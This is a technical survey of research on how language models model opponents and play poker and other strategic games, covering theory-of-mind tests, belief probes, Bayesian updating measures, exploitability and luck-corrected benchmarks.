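In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied whether language models build opponent models during play. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played Texas hold'em in 100-hand sessions. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether their instructions included poker strategy. They ran five sessions for each of the four combinations, which gave about 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one hand.

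Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the notes for theory of mind on the following scale:

| Level | Content of the notes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent |
| 1 | Frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds |
| 2 | Labels, such as "aggressive" |
| 3 | Predictions of what the opponent will do in a given situation |
| 4 | Plans based on the opponent model |
| 5 | What the opponent thinks about the agent |

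GPT-4o rated a sample of 127 notes again and gave about 80% of them the same level. The ten sessions without memory all scored 0. With memory, the average maximum level was 3.0 for agents with strategy advice and 2.8 for those without, though Lin and Hou report some individual notes at level 5.

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary for this behaviour, but their design largely guaranteed that result. They based the ratings on the agents' notes and barred the agents without memory from writing any. Those agents still had game information in their context windows, so they may have formed opponent models without recording them. The opponent models were also not entirely spontaneous, because the instructions without strategy advice told the agents to track their opponents.

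The agents' play is a more independent test. Among agents given strategy advice, those with memory followed a standard chart in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for those without memory. This suggests that the notes affected how the agents played. But only 55% of 56 labels correctly described how an opponent differed from the others, a result that chance could explain. Since all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few real differences to find.

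### Leaving the calculation to a solver

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (ICLR 2026) introduces ToolPoker, which has the language model call a poker solver. At each decision, the model sends one query and receives a recommended action, the hand's chance of winning and the opponent's likely range of hands. It adds these to its reasoning before acting. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small open-weight model that first learns from a small set of worked examples containing such queries. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for matching the solver's action, keeping to the required format and making queries that work.

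Over 100 games per pairing, ToolPoker lost 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em and 5 to a neural version of CFR in limit Texas hold'em. Without tools or training, the same model lost 68.5 and 101 chips. Because the solver supplies the action, these results mainly show how reliably the model uses the solver. They also provide little evidence of how well it can exploit weak opponents, since the training rewards equilibrium play against everyone.

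### Training through play

The ToolPoker paper also reports an attempt to train the skill into the model itself. Both versions below first learned to imitate solver play. One then trained through self-play and was rewarded only for the result. The other was rewarded for each decision, based on the regret a CFR solver calculated for the chosen action. The table shows average chips won over 100 games against a range of programs and language models.

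| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn poker | Leduc hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None | −28.8 | −47.9 |
| Imitation, then self-play | +10.7 | −72.6 |
| Imitation, then regret-based rewards | +17.1 | −9.8 |

Self-play helped in Kuhn poker but made the model worse in Leduc hold'em. A likely reason is that the result of a hand is a noisy measure of how good each decision in it was. Regret-based rewards reduce this problem, but they require a solver, and the model could call that solver directly during play. These results come from one small model released in 2024, so they are weak evidence about what self-play could do for current frontier models.

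### Cost, strength, legibility and transfer

Chen and colleagues tested several designs against the same six playing styles in Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. Payoffs are averaged over 360 games. The last column gives the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the language model processed.

| Agent | Leduc hold'em | Liar's dice | Goofspiel | Tokens per game of liar's dice |
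|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 | 3,265 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 0.717 | 0.222 | 2.247 | 122,853 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.817 | 0.472 | 2.836 | 543,649 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 | 10,837 |
| Equilibrium program, no language model | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 | 0 |

Reasoning about the opponent helped most in Goofspiel, where Hypothetical Minds earned almost twice as much as the plain model. In liar's dice, Hypothetical Minds used 167 times as many tokens as the plain model, 94% of them for the history of play. SAGE earned about as much as Hypothetical Minds in both games and used 2% as many tokens in liar's dice. It represents its belief about the opponent's playing style as a short list of probabilities, so the model doesn't have to work through the whole history each time.

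SAGE's creators ran this comparison themselves. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Suspicion-Agent's liar's dice payoff is also doubtful, because its reported win rate of 73% would normally give a payoff of about 0.45. SAGE lost to Hypothetical Minds by 1.65 chips per game when the two played each other at Leduc hold'em.

Notes, hypotheses and graphs are easy to read, but a language model can write down one belief and act on another. Cicero's intents are more informative about how it will act, because the same plan guides both its messages and its orders.

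Prompt-based designs are the easiest to move to a new game. Liu and colleagues used theirs in four games without retraining the model. SAGE, ToolPoker and Cicero need resources that someone negotiating to buy a house, for example, is unlikely to have. SAGE needs a policy close to equilibrium and a list of playing styles. With a more exploitable policy, its payoff in Leduc hold'em fell from 1.139 to 0.825, not far above the plain model's. ToolPoker needs a solver, and Cicero needed tens of thousands of human games with the players' conversations.

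## Testing whether a model tracks beliefs and other minds

A language model can describe an opponent correctly and then act without using that description. It can also do well only because its habits happen to suit the opponent. Researchers test whether a model tracks what others know and intend by asking it questions, observing its actions, or examining its internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

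Suppose a model plays Kuhn poker as player 2, holds a queen and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack two-thirds of the time. The chance that the opponent holds a jack is then 2/5, so the model should call.

| Test | Question in this example | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Does the model give the chance of a jack as about 40%? | It can state the right belief | Whether it uses the belief when it acts, or recalled a familiar answer |
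| Watching behaviour | Does the model call? | Its choice suits this opponent | Whether a belief led to the choice, since a model that always calls also passes |
| Reading activations | Can a simple formula recover the chance of a jack from the activations? | The information is there | Whether the model uses it |

A failure can also have different causes. A model that wrongly folds may have the wrong belief, but it may instead have misread the payoffs or given an answer that the test software could not interpret.

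### The dispute over false-belief stories

The use of questions about stories to test belief tracking comes from child psychology. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts an object in one container and leaves, Anne moves it to another, and the child says where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to distinguish where Sally thinks the object is from where it actually is.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, recounts how this test became controversial for language models. In 2023 Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made the models fail. For example, making the container transparent changes the right answer but very few of the words, so a model that matches familiar patterns gets it wrong. In 2024 Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75%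 of a larger set of tasks and compared this rate to that of six-year-old children. Other teams found adult-level results on some tests and brittle performance on others.

Results from more recent models have largely settled the dispute over scores on the standard question. Ackerman tested six models without letting them reason in writing, and they answered it correctly 99.7% of the time. But stories that pose this question are common in training data, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model can use the same ability in an unfamiliar situation.

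### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only prediction. The paper calls predicting others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting rationally to that behaviour functional theory of mind. People who can predict a partner's behaviour usually act on the prediction, but a language model may not.

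Literal theory of mind can be scored by the share of correct predictions. For functional theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues use regret:

Δ = Σ (*r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward of the best policy against the same partner. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary agent that always makes the best response to the model's predictions. If this regret is low and the model's own regret is high, the model predicts well but doesn't use its predictions.

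In the simplest test, the partner played the same action for 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The best policy wins every round and earns one point per round, while random play averages zero, a regret of 1 per round.

| Agent | Correct predictions | Regret per round when acting on the predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
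| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted almost every move but still played about as badly as random. DeepSeek's reasoning model often gave wrong predictions when asked, but it played well against a simple partner. Against a partner that responded to its moves, its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B which action its partner was about to take, its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the counting program. Bad predictions were therefore not the only obstacle. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between predicting a partner's action and responding well to it still matters.

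Random play is also the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so an agent can have zero exploitability and still fail this test completely. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play is a reasonable aim when all the agents are capable AI systems. They argue that adapting matters more with people and with agents that play badly, as in most uses of language models.

### Making the model act on what others know

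Ackerman's test turns the false-belief story into a game. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. A short text describes who enters and leaves a room and who moves objects between containers there. One player then has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask or tell another player what a container holds. Telling a teammate who has to answer is worth the half point if the teammate missed a swap, but wastes it if the teammate saw the swap.

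Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, along with ten people to check that the task was clear. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the four tasks. Some newer models matched the people at judging what others knew, but none did much better than chance at recognizing that the character it played might have missed something after leaving the room. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

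Two control experiments help explain the errors that the more capable models made when they could not reason in writing. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, and the other kept the story but asked the model a question about it instead of asking for an action. The table gives average accuracy.

| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Acting on a list | Answering a question |
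|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Its teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The models' high scores when given the list show that they understood the rules and could choose the right action once they had the facts. On the last task, they could state the teammate's false belief almost perfectly but often acted wrongly. This was partly because the question covered only false beliefs, while the game also required them to stay silent when the teammate already believed the truth. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they tended to tell the teammate anyway.

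Ackerman also tried to make the stories harder in two ways. Adding events that changed nobody's beliefs had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, but adding changes in what someone knew or believed lowered it. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs, at least those of other players.

Working out what a partner does not know is harder still. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a cook and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "galley" and "time". If both know both professions, they should choose "galley" because it relates to both. If only the cook knows the other's profession, both should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession,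 each should ignore its own and choose "time".

Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models failed almost completely unless the instructions told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. Models that chose wrongly usually picked the word that fitted their own profession.

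The comparison may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro because that model wrote the scenarios. It was also the only full-size frontier model tested, so its lead doesn't show how other models at that level would do.

In other experiments, researchers infer depth of reasoning from a long series of choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how its own choices would influence the employee. GPT-5 did about as well as the people over 150 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and outperformed them.

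Asking for a prediction before each choice improved the payoffs of all three older models in the inspection game. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, yet its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so asking for predictions may have helped by making the models' choices less predictable. A higher payoff on its own is therefore weak evidence of a better opponent model.

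### Reading beliefs from activations

A probe is a small program that researchers train to recover a particular fact from a model's activations. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *W* and *b* are numbers learned from games in which the researchers know the hidden fact. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Because a linear probe can do little calculation, accurate predictions suggest that the model has already done most of the calculation needed to identify the hidden fact.

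A probe meant to detect where Sally, a character in a false-belief story, thinks an object is may instead detect where the object really is. The two can be told apart only in stories where Sally is wrong. Ackerman cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, as evidence that probes can identify belief states.

Sobotka and colleagues used probes to study hidden information in games. They compared the probes' estimates, which they call internal beliefs, with the answers the models gave when asked, their verbal beliefs. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and they played three kinds of game:

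- In repeated matrix games with two actions per player, the opponent's fixed probabilities of choosing each action were hidden.
- An enlarged Kuhn poker had three players, 20 cards and up to three betting rounds, and the opponents' cards were hidden.
- In The Chameleon, each of four players gives a one-word clue about a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in. The hidden facts were the word and the chameleon's identity.

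The probes read the activations at the last point before the model chose an action. They were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the matrix games. It estimated how often the opponent chose each action almost as well as the probe did, but this requires little more than counting. The probe also predicted the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type better than chance, while the simple predictor did not. The model had therefore calculated something not directly in the record.

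The comparison with verbal beliefs still gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on about 2,600 labelled matrix games while the models had to answer without practice. Some of the difference may come from this training rather than from knowledge that the models failed to report.

The probes became less accurate when the inference took more steps. When there were two possible opponent types, each with a stated strategy, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When each type had different strategies for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

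A model with a low probe score could still play well. In a version that gave the models the payoffs in all three conditions, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response 94% of the time in the last condition, more often than in the first. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have chosen its action directly from the payoffs and the record of play, without first identifying the opponent's type.

### Whether beliefs change by the right amount

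A belief can be roughly right and still respond badly to new evidence. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) measures how closely a model's updates follow Bayes' rule. For two possibilities *z* and *z*′, the observed update in round *t* is the change in their log odds:

Δ̂<sub>*t*</sub> = log[*b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*) ÷ *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*′)] − log[*b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*z*) ÷ *b*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*z*′)]

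The update that Bayes' rule requires depends on how probable the new evidence *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is under each possibility:

Λ<sub>*t*</sub> = log[P(*o*<sub>*t*</sub> | *z*) ÷ P(*o*<sub>*t*</sub> | *z*′)]

The BCC is the correlation between Δ̂<sub>*t*</sub> and Λ<sub>*t*</sub> over many games. A value of 1 means the updates are proportional to the correct ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

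Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker bluffs with either two-thirds or one-third of jacks, and a model considers both equally likely. If player 1 bets with a jack, the required update is log 2, or 0.69. If player 1 checks with a jack, it is −0.69. A model that moves from 50% to 60% after a bet, and to 40% after a check, makes updates of only 0.41 and −0.41. Its BCC is still 1, because the updates are proportional to the correct ones. The slope of the line relating observed to required updates is 0.58, which shows that the model reacts too little. An evaluator needs both numbers and a separate measure of accuracy, since a model can update perfectly from a bad starting belief.

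Internal beliefs began with a higher BCC than verbal ones, but both scores fell over time. The internal BCC dropped to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, the slope also fell from about 1 to well below 1, so the model reacted less and less to new evidence. In round 15, its activations represented the opponent's first and latest actions most clearly and those in the middle least clearly. An opponent might exploit this by behaving well at first and saving its worst behaviour for the middle of a long interaction.

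In the poker game and The Chameleon, Sobotka and colleagues took the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule from the language models' own behaviour. The scores for these games measure whether beliefs fit how the models play, so they don't depend on an outside standard of good play.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared each of 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated in two-player poker with two exact posteriors, one computed from the cards alone and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, but only by 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The model gave very weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

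The model changed its beliefs, but the changes were almost unrelated to the evidence. Their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. A regression slope alone could hide this problem. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so here it would be roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which would look like caution even though the model is overreacting at random.

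The correct posterior after an opponent acts depends on the opponent's policy. If the model being tested doesn't know that policy, it may answer wrongly because it assumed a different one rather than because it failed to apply Bayes' rule.

### Whether the model uses what it knows

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if they had played the best response to their internal beliefs. Their expected payoff would have risen in about 95% of the games, but this figure counts even tiny gains, which are possible whenever a model gives the worse action any probability. The size of the potential gain is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B's own play covered only 34% of the distance between random play and the best possible play, and acting on its internal belief would have closed 96% of the remaining distance.

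This shows that the activations contained enough information for much better play, but not that the models used that information as a belief. To test whether it influenced the models' choices, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction the probe had learned. In the matrix games, the choices moved towards the expected ones in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was close to chance. Either the models make little use of the belief, or the probe picks out only part of what guides their choices.

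One much simpler cause of the poor choices was a bias toward the label "A". Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled "A", but a much lower one when it was labeled "B". When Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels, the model's preference stayed with the letter. Putting the internal belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

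These are small models by current standards. Only the companies that make the leading models can probe their activations, so Sobotka and colleagues could only repeat the verbal tests on GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, usually stated much more accurate beliefs. Their updates still deteriorated over time, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini could have earned more by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. The gap between stated beliefs and actions therefore shrinks in better models but can return when the game becomes slightly harder.

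In models that reason in writing, researchers can also follow a belief as it forms. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used probes at successive points in a model's reasoning to estimate whether it had identified its opponent and whether it would defect. The final action correlated with the content of the belief and with how early the belief became stable. Identifying the opponent mattered most when the best response was to cooperate, because an uncertain model tended to defect anyway. A test in which defecting is always the best response could therefore make a model seem to understand its opponent when it does not.

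*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny, 2025) examines beliefs, the evaluation of options and the final choice separately, and reaches a more favourable view. It concludes that coherent beliefs, reasoning about reasoning and new rules of thumb can emerge from training on language. This is compatible with the failures above, because an agent that makes the best response to a wrong belief is coherent but can still lose.

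### How bad data can look like strategy

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found serious errors in the first version of their own study of 1,855 games among seven models. In one game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. A player earns 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation, so a challenge breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff.

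The test software limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models used up this limit before answering, and the software silently substituted a fixed move. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns in the bluffing game, so the strategic profile in the first version described the software's substitute moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the substitute move was to defect. In an auction, it was the equilibrium bid, which made a model that had not answered appear to play perfectly.

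The first version reported that bluffing settled close to an equilibrium rate of 34%. The recorded rate fell to about 34%, but largely because the substitute moves never bluffed. Among valid responses, it stayed between 48% and 64%. The 34% target was also wrong, because the study measured bluffing only in rounds where players held 3 or less. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun later computed, players bluff with a 1 or a 2 and are otherwise honest, so they bluff in one-third of all rounds but in two-thirds of the rounds the study measured.

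Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew another headline result, a correlation of −0.95 between skill at judging a partner's confidence and skill at bluffing, which had suggested a trade-off between empathy and competitive ability. Only four models had enough valid data on both skills, and among these the correlation was −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to +0.85.

The wording of the rules could also change the result. The study described the bluffing game as a story, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time with all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the story and 65% to 67% with the other two. The paper's first version reported zero bluffing for both models under the new wordings because the analysis treated missing data as zeros. The corrected comparison is still flawed because the descriptions also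 differed in how clearly they showed which claims were legal.

A baseline that assumes each AI model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models did. A bluffing rate close to equilibrium is therefore not evidence that an AI model arrived at that rate by reasoning.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by testing belief and action separately, in a game small enough to solve exactly. Kuhn poker is suitable, and the procedure needs only a few steps:

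1. Write pairs of cases that differ in a single relevant fact. In both cases, the model holds a queen and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets kings. If the opponent bluffs with one jack in six, the chance of a jack is 1/7 and the model should fold. If the opponent bluffs with two jacks in three, the chance is 2/5 and it should call. A model that always calls or always folds will get one of them wrong.
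2. Ask for the belief and the action in separate runs, because stating a belief can change the action. In a third run, give the model the correct belief and ask only for the action. If it still chooses badly, the problem lies in how it handles payoffs or makes its choice.
3. Divide the loss into two parts. Against the frequent bluffer, folding costs 0.6 of a chip compared with calling. If the model puts the chance of a jack at 20%, folding is the best response to that belief, so the whole loss comes from the belief. If it says 40% and folds, the whole loss comes from the choice.
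4. Repeat the test over many hands without revealing how often the opponent bluffs. Record accuracy, the BCC and the slope in each round, and compare the results with those of a program that simply counts. Then change the opponent's policy partway through to see whether the model notices.
5. Swap the action labels, reorder the information and reword the rules without changing the game. Save every raw response, give the model enough room to finish, and report missing or unreadable answers separately. The evaluator should also look for signs that the model suspects a test.
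6. If the activations are available, train a linear probe on one set of games and test it on another. Compare it with an equally simple predictor that sees only the record of play, then change the activations along the probe's direction. If the model's choices don't move as expected, the evaluator can report that the information is present but not that the model acts on it.

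## Measuring how well an agent plays

Testing an agent's beliefs and choices separately helps to find the cause of a mistake, but an evaluator also needs to measure how well the agent plays overall. Four measures are common.

| Yardstick | What the evaluator needs | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | The agent's full policy, and a game small enough to search completely | How hard the weakness is to find |
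| Approximate best response | The agent's policy, and a program that searches for ways to beat it | Weaknesses the program doesn't find |
| Matches against a fixed strong opponent | Only the agent's moves | Weaknesses this opponent doesn't attack |
| A tournament | Only the agents' moves | Any absolute standard, since the score depends on who else takes part |

Computing exact exploitability is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. The no-limit game has about 10<sup>160</sup>. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) argue that even where exploitability can be computed, it can fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. A strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also recording how much training an opponent needs to find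 the weakness.

### Strong programs that were easy to exploit

Local best response (LBR) is a cheap way to look for weaknesses in a poker program. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, let LBR query the program's policy for every private hand it could hold. LBR uses the answers to update the program's range by Bayes' rule, then looks one action ahead. When there is no bet to match, it values a bet of size *a* at

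*U*(*a*) = *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × *a*]

Here *f* is the probability that the program folds, and *w* is LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose LBR holds a jack in Kuhn poker, and the program folds every queen and calls with every king. The pot is 2, *f* is 1/2 and *w* is 0, so LBR bluffs, because a bet is worth half a chip more than giving up.

The formula assumes that nobody bets again after LBR's action, so it leaves out the value of checking a king to invite a bluff. But LBR makes only legal moves, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a true best response, the worst-case opponent, would win.

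Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Poker results are usually given in bb/100, the number of big blinds won or lost per hundred hands. With 97.5% confidence, each program was exploitable for more than 318 bb/100, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100. Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical, which led the programs to bet heavily on hands they had misjudged.

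The competition results had not revealed this, since less than 2.4 bb/100 separated the top three programs in their matches. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, but it lost more to LBR, about 402 bb/100 compared with 330 for Act1.

A low LBR score does not show that a program is hard to exploit. One program distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. When LBR was limited to the same actions, it lost 54 bb/100 to this program, although a full best response using those actions would have won 9 bb/100. When LBR could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240 bb/100.

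Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's one-step formula with an opponent trained by search and reinforcement learning. This is possible because the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem once the tested agent's policy is fixed. In a simplified version of hold'em, the trained opponent found 99% of the possible gain against random play, compared with 65% for LBR. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found only 69% and LBR found 99%, so an evaluator has reason to try both. In Leduc hold'em, a near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 chips per game from a weak learned agent, and the trained opponent won about three times as much.

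### Removing luck from the score

A single hand of no-limit hold'em is weak evidence of skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. With that much noise, a player who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100) needs about 260,000 hands to show with 95% confidence that their true win rate is above zero. In 2015, professionals beat the program Claudico by over 9 bb/100 in 80,000 hands, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

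Paired deals remove some of the luck. Two agents play the same deal twice, swapping seats, so in Kuhn poker each gets the king once. Pairing doesn't remove luck in the play, such as when an agent randomly bluffs and the opponent happens to hold the king. Lisý and Bowling combined paired deals with another technique and narrowed their confidence intervals by only about 20%.

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, goes further. It starts with an estimate *u* of how much each possible card is worth to a player. After the deal, it adds a correction to the player's result:

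correction = Σ P(*x*) × *u*(*x*) − *u*(*x*<sub>dealt</sub>)

The sum runs over every card *x* that could have been dealt. At a Kuhn equilibrium, a jack is worth −1 to player 1, a queen −1/3 and a king 7/6, for an average of −1/18. The corrections are therefore +17/18 for a jack, +5/18 for a queen and −22/18 for a king. If player 1 wins one chip with a king, the corrected score is −2/9, because a king is worth more than that on average. The three corrections average zero whatever estimates are used, so the method favours neither player, though poor estimates leave more noise in the score.

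If the evaluator knows one player's policy, AIVAT can treat that player's random choices like dealt cards. It can also average the result over all the hands that player might have held, weighted by how likely each was to lead to the observed play. This works because the opponent couldn't see the hand and would have acted the same way against any of them. Together, these steps cut the standard deviation in no-limit hold'em from 13 big blinds to 4, so an evaluation needs about a tenth of the hands, or 25,000 instead of 260,000 in the example above.

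The method is fair only if the evaluator fixes the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this on 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals. When they deliberately tuned the estimates to the data, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other tunings, they could make any given player appear to be a winner or a loser. Pluribus had lost chips overall, and only the properly applied correction showed that it was superhuman. Kim and Sandholm also found a way to weight the estimates that needs up to 43% fewer hands but risks some bias.

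### Language models against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used AIVAT to test language models at two-player no-limit hold'em. The opponent, GTO Wizard AI, approximates equilibrium play and had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100. AIVAT works without access to the language model's policy because the evaluators know GTO Wizard AI's policy. Each model played 5,000 separate hands without tools. The table gives selected results in bb/100, with one standard deviation after the ± sign.

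| Player | Corrected for luck | Chips actually won or lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folding | −64.6 ± 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 13.1 | −173.1 |

All the models lost, but without the correction GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to beat a superhuman program. The best result improved greatly in under three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3. The top three models are too close to rank with confidence. For scale, Provost and colleagues say a strong professional usually wins around 5 bb/100.

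Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit. It once treated the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades as suited, which made the hand look better than it was. GPT-4 sometimes got its hand entirely wrong.

The models also mixed their actions too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An opponent who noticed this pattern could infer that a second raise meant a strong hand.

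GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit that pattern. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The first is choosing an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses value even against a perfect opponent. The second is choosing acceptable actions at the wrong frequencies, which loses nothing against an equilibrium policy. The nit in Kuhn poker makes only errors of the second kind, so it would score zero on a benchmark of this type.

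A model that loses 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI is therefore exploitable for at least about that much, and probably much more. Finding out how much more with LBR would be expensive, because LBR may need the model's response with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards. GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands cost $1,041, so the same number with LBR could cost up to $1.4 million, even with only one bet size to consider.

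### Newly generated games

Language models are trained on a lot of text about poker, so some of their skill at it may be recall. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player card games with betting and hidden information. In one of these games, players hold three cards each from a deck of eight, can risk a chip to peek at one of their opponent's cards, and lose three points at the end for every king they hold.

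Twelve models played 50 generated games in 40,412 matches with paired deals. GENSTRAT rates each model by its average chip margin, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 chips per game, followed by GPT-5.4 (+0.64) and two Gemini models (+0.63 each). Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had +0.45, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. Astra's 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.94, so its lead over the next three is uncertain.

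The ranking closely matched the models' combined results in six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation (rank correlation 0.95).

Shadarevian and colleagues could solve 27 of the 50 games, and compared the models with equilibrium play in those games. In matches against the equilibrium, the frontier models roughly broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. An analysis of single decisions from the tournament gave similar results, with GPT-6 Astra choosing an action that lost nothing against equilibrium play 99.1% of the time.

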